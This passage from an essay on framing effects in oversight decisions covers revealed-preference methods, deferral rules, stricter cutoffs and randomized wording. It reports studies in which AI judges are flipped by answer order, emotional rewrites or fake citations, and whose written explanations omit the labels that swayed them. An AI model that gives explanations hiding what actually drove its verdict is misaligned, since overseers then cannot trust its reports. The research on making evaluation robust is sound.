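In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use only the choices that no frame reverses. Roughly, they rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. By this standard, an overseer would count as favouring approval only if every wording produced a yes. The two-yes rule applies the same test with two wordings. Under weak assumptions, the ranking never forms a cycle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. Bernheim and Rangel also show that it ranks as many pairs of options as any criterion can without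 overruling a choice.

Both approaches require knowing what one person would choose under several frames, but most experiments show each person only one. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about consistent choosers from such data. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme when the wording was about lives saved, and 22% chose it when the wording was about deaths. Suppose the wording about lives saved never pushes anyone away from the certain programme. Then 22% would choose it under both wordings, 28% would choose the gamble under both, and 50% would switch. Among the consistent half, 22 out of 50, or 44%, prefer the certain programme.

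One objection is that these methods give no answer in close cases, which are the ones an overseer needs help with. In the disease problem, they leave out half the participants.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion doesn't settle every comparison, but argue that it can be refined in principled ways. For instance, an organisation could refine the two-yes rule by discarding an answer if the overseer had clearly misread the question. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that their method approaches standard economic analysis as the anomalies become small. In the example with 1,000 proposals, shifts of ±0.05 would leave only 4% undecided, while shifts of ±1 would leave 68%. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the approach on similar grounds, arguing that useful theories of behaviour generally assume a good deal of underlying coherence.

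Goldin and Reck try to extend the estimate to everyone. This requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame, and they develop tools for studying that relationship, using data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. In the disease problem, if the people who switched had the same preferences as the others, 44% of people overall would prefer the certain programme. If the two wordings moved all leanings equally far in opposite directions, then under the normal model the figure would be 46%. Without some such assumption, it could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

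These answers work well for an economist who wants to know what a population prefers. They help less with a single proposal, because knowing that 46% of people lean towards approval doesn't tell one undecided overseer what to do. For that overseer, a split answer is mainly a reason to find out more before deciding.

### A third answer

An overseer can do that only if the process allows a third answer, such as "defer" or "I need more evidence". In the example, suppose the overseer defers whenever the leaning is within 0.2 of the cutoff. A favourable shift of 0.2 then moves some proposals from rejection to deferral and others from deferral to approval, but none straight from rejection to approval. About 155 answers change, roughly twice as many as with a single cutoff, because the process now has two boundaries. Each change matters less, provided deferral leads to a real investigation.

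Deferring a decision often has the same effect as approving or rejecting the proposal. If a command runs automatically unless someone objects within an hour, deferring the decision for two hours approves it. If a product can't launch without approval, deferring the decision for a year may end the project. An organisation that defers should specify who will gather the evidence and by when, and choose a temporary arrangement that it can reverse, such as running the system on a small scale.

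*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a third option, deferral, with AI evaluators. An evaluator called Jev compared pairs of answers in both orders. If its average confidence was above a threshold, the system accepted its verdict. Otherwise, the system deferred to GPT-6, a slower and more expensive model. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system deferred on 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live run on 510 of the pairs, it took a median of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6.

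The savings were smaller on two new sets of harder problems, where the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to defer 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues also found that about 100 labelled examples from the task are enough to set a fairly safe threshold. Setting it cautiously, so that accuracy would probably hold up even if the sample was unusually favourable, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

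Deferring unsure verdicts catches nearly all the reversals caused by answer order. Swapping the two answers changed 95 of Jev's 1,850 verdicts, and only three of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Deferral is much less useful against stronger cues. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it misjudged 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, an emotional rewrite of the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts the models had given with a probability above 0.9, and a fake citation flipped 14%. Deferring only unsure verdicts would have missed all of these errors and reversals.

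Who receives the deferred case also matters. Lukassen and colleagues found that when a cue flipped a decision model's verdict, it also flipped a recent language model's verdict 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the decision model's verdict had stayed the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* examined 83 confident errors by Jev that every other judge had also scored. The median verdict of three language models repeated Jev's mistake in all 83. A majority vote can amplify a shift that affects every voter. Similarly, a second overseer who reads the same description may share the first one's error, so new evidence would help more than another opinion on the same evidence.

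Asking AI evaluators to explain their verdicts is a poor way to find the cases that need deferral. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models compared answers that carried irrelevant labels, such as a recent or an old date. The labels changed many verdicts, but the written explanations rarely mentioned them. Two models acknowledged the dates, but swapping the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points.

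When the overseer is a person, waiting before deciding might help. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, argue that a frame's effect on a buyer is likely to be temporary, because the buyer encounters the frame only at the point of sale, and the effects of irrelevant, infrequent inputs fade faster. They infer this from theories of cognition and do not measure how long an overseer should wait. If the overseer rereads the presenter's description just before deciding, the effect may well return.

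### A stricter cutoff

An organisation that worries mainly about bad approvals can require a higher leaning before it says yes. Raising the cutoff by 0.2 cancels a favourable shift of that size, but it also rejects 79 deserving proposals when the descriptions are neutral, about 16% of all the deserving ones, and 155 when the descriptions are unfavourable.

Raising the cutoff moves the sensitive zone rather than removing it, because a presenter can then push proposals just below the new cutoff over it. The table shows the effect of a favourable shift of 0.2 at different cutoffs.

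| Cutoff | Approved with neutral wording | Extra approvals from favourable wording | Extra approvals as a share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 79 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 421 | 79 | 16% |
| 1 | 159 | 53 | 25% |
| 2 | 23 | 13 | 37% |

Fewer decisions are reversed at high cutoffs, but only because few proposals have leanings in that range. The number of approvals falls faster than the number of reversals, so a growing share of approvals depends on the wording. An organisation that approves only the most outstanding proposals may therefore be choosing partly by how they were presented.

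With a cutoff of 2, those extra approvals are still good proposals if the leaning is accurate, because each has a leaning of at least 1.8 under a neutral description. The harm comes from the 477 proposals with leanings between 0 and 2 that the organisation rejects under neutral wording. If wrong approvals do far more harm than wrong rejections, the cutoff should already be high. Raising it further to guard against framing moves it away from the level that gives the best results, and how far to raise it depends on the size of the framing shift, which the organisation has probably never measured.

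### Taking the wording away from the presenter

An organisation can also write several descriptions and choose one at random for each proposal. If favourable and unfavourable wordings are equally likely, the example still produces about 79 wrong decisions, but half are now wrong rejections, so the approval rate returns to 50%.

This stops the presenter from saving the favourable wording for bad proposals, the practice that caused the loss of 5,000 in the previous section's example. An applicant may still lose because of an unlucky draw, which is hard to defend to that applicant.

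The organisation should make a separate draw for each proposal, because a single draw would push every decision the same way, as New York State's ballot lottery did.

Randomizing the order costs nothing extra with AI evaluators, but chance then decides the 8% to 25% of pairs for which Lukassen and colleagues found that the two orders gave different results. Asking in both orders is usually better when a second request costs a fraction of a cent. Hearing every case twice could double the length of a 15-expert committee's meeting, so random wording is more attractive there.

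Alternatively, an independent person can write every description, or presenters can fill in a standard template. Either makes it harder for presenters to try a hundred wordings and pick the best one. But an independent writer who tends to put risks first would lower every leaning a little, and a template can also affect the verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues changed about 5% of the typical decision model's verdicts by moving identical text from one request format to another. A fixed format therefore treats all proposals alike, but the verdicts still depend on the format.

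An independent writer may also know less about the proposal than the presenter does, and checking the details takes time. The presenter usually still decides which tests to run, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and can choose an easy test even if the writer describes it neutrally.
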